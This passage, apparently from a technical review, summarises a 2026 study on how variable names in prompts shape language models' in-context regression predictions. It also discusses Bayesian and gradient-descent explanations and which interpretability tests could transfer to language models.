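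In *Variable names provide priors*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 20 scientific datasets. With five examples, the language models explained 18% to 43% of the variation in the outputs, while TabPFN and two tree-based methods explained almost none. With 100 examples, the two groups performed about equally well. Results were similar on six datasets released after the models' training data ended, so memorization can't explain all of the results.

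Much of the early advantage came from the names of the variables. The table shows how much they improved the explained share of variation with five examples, compared with prompts without names:

| Names in the prompt | Improvement |
|---|---|
| Correct | 0.34 |
| Correct, but with rescaled values | 0.23 |
| Attached to the wrong variables | 0.05 |
| From an unrelated field | −0.06 |

To separate this prior knowledge from the examples, Ma and colleagues used physical formulas such as the bending of a beam, which depends much more on the beam's depth than on its width. The two variables had equal values in every example, so the examples could not show which mattered more. Predictions matched what the variable names implied, and swapping the names usually reversed the predicted relation. When some examples contradicted the names, predictions moved gradually towards the examples.

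A simple Bayesian model was fitted to prompts in which at most five of the 20 examples were contradictory. It then predicted the shift well on prompts with more contradictory examples, for every language model except DeepSeek. This supports a Bayesian account less than it seems to, because many rules produce a steady shift. For example, a learner that began with the relation the names suggest and took a few gradient steps towards the examples would also shift. Ma and colleagues describe their evidence as behavioural and leave open which mechanism produces the shift.

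### Which tests transfer

Changing the prior is the most useful method to carry over to language models. Swapping variable names changes a language model's prior without retraining it. Tests of order and drift do not require a known prior, and interventions on activations also work in large models.

The tests that distinguish between algorithms could also work on language models. A researcher could give an open model lists of numbers, rescale the outputs, and read a prediction from every layer to see whether the predictions improve at the pace of gradient descent or of Newton's method. The studies above don't do this, so they provide no evidence that a language model fits a hidden linear model by gradient descent, GD++ or Newton's method when it does regression from a prompt.
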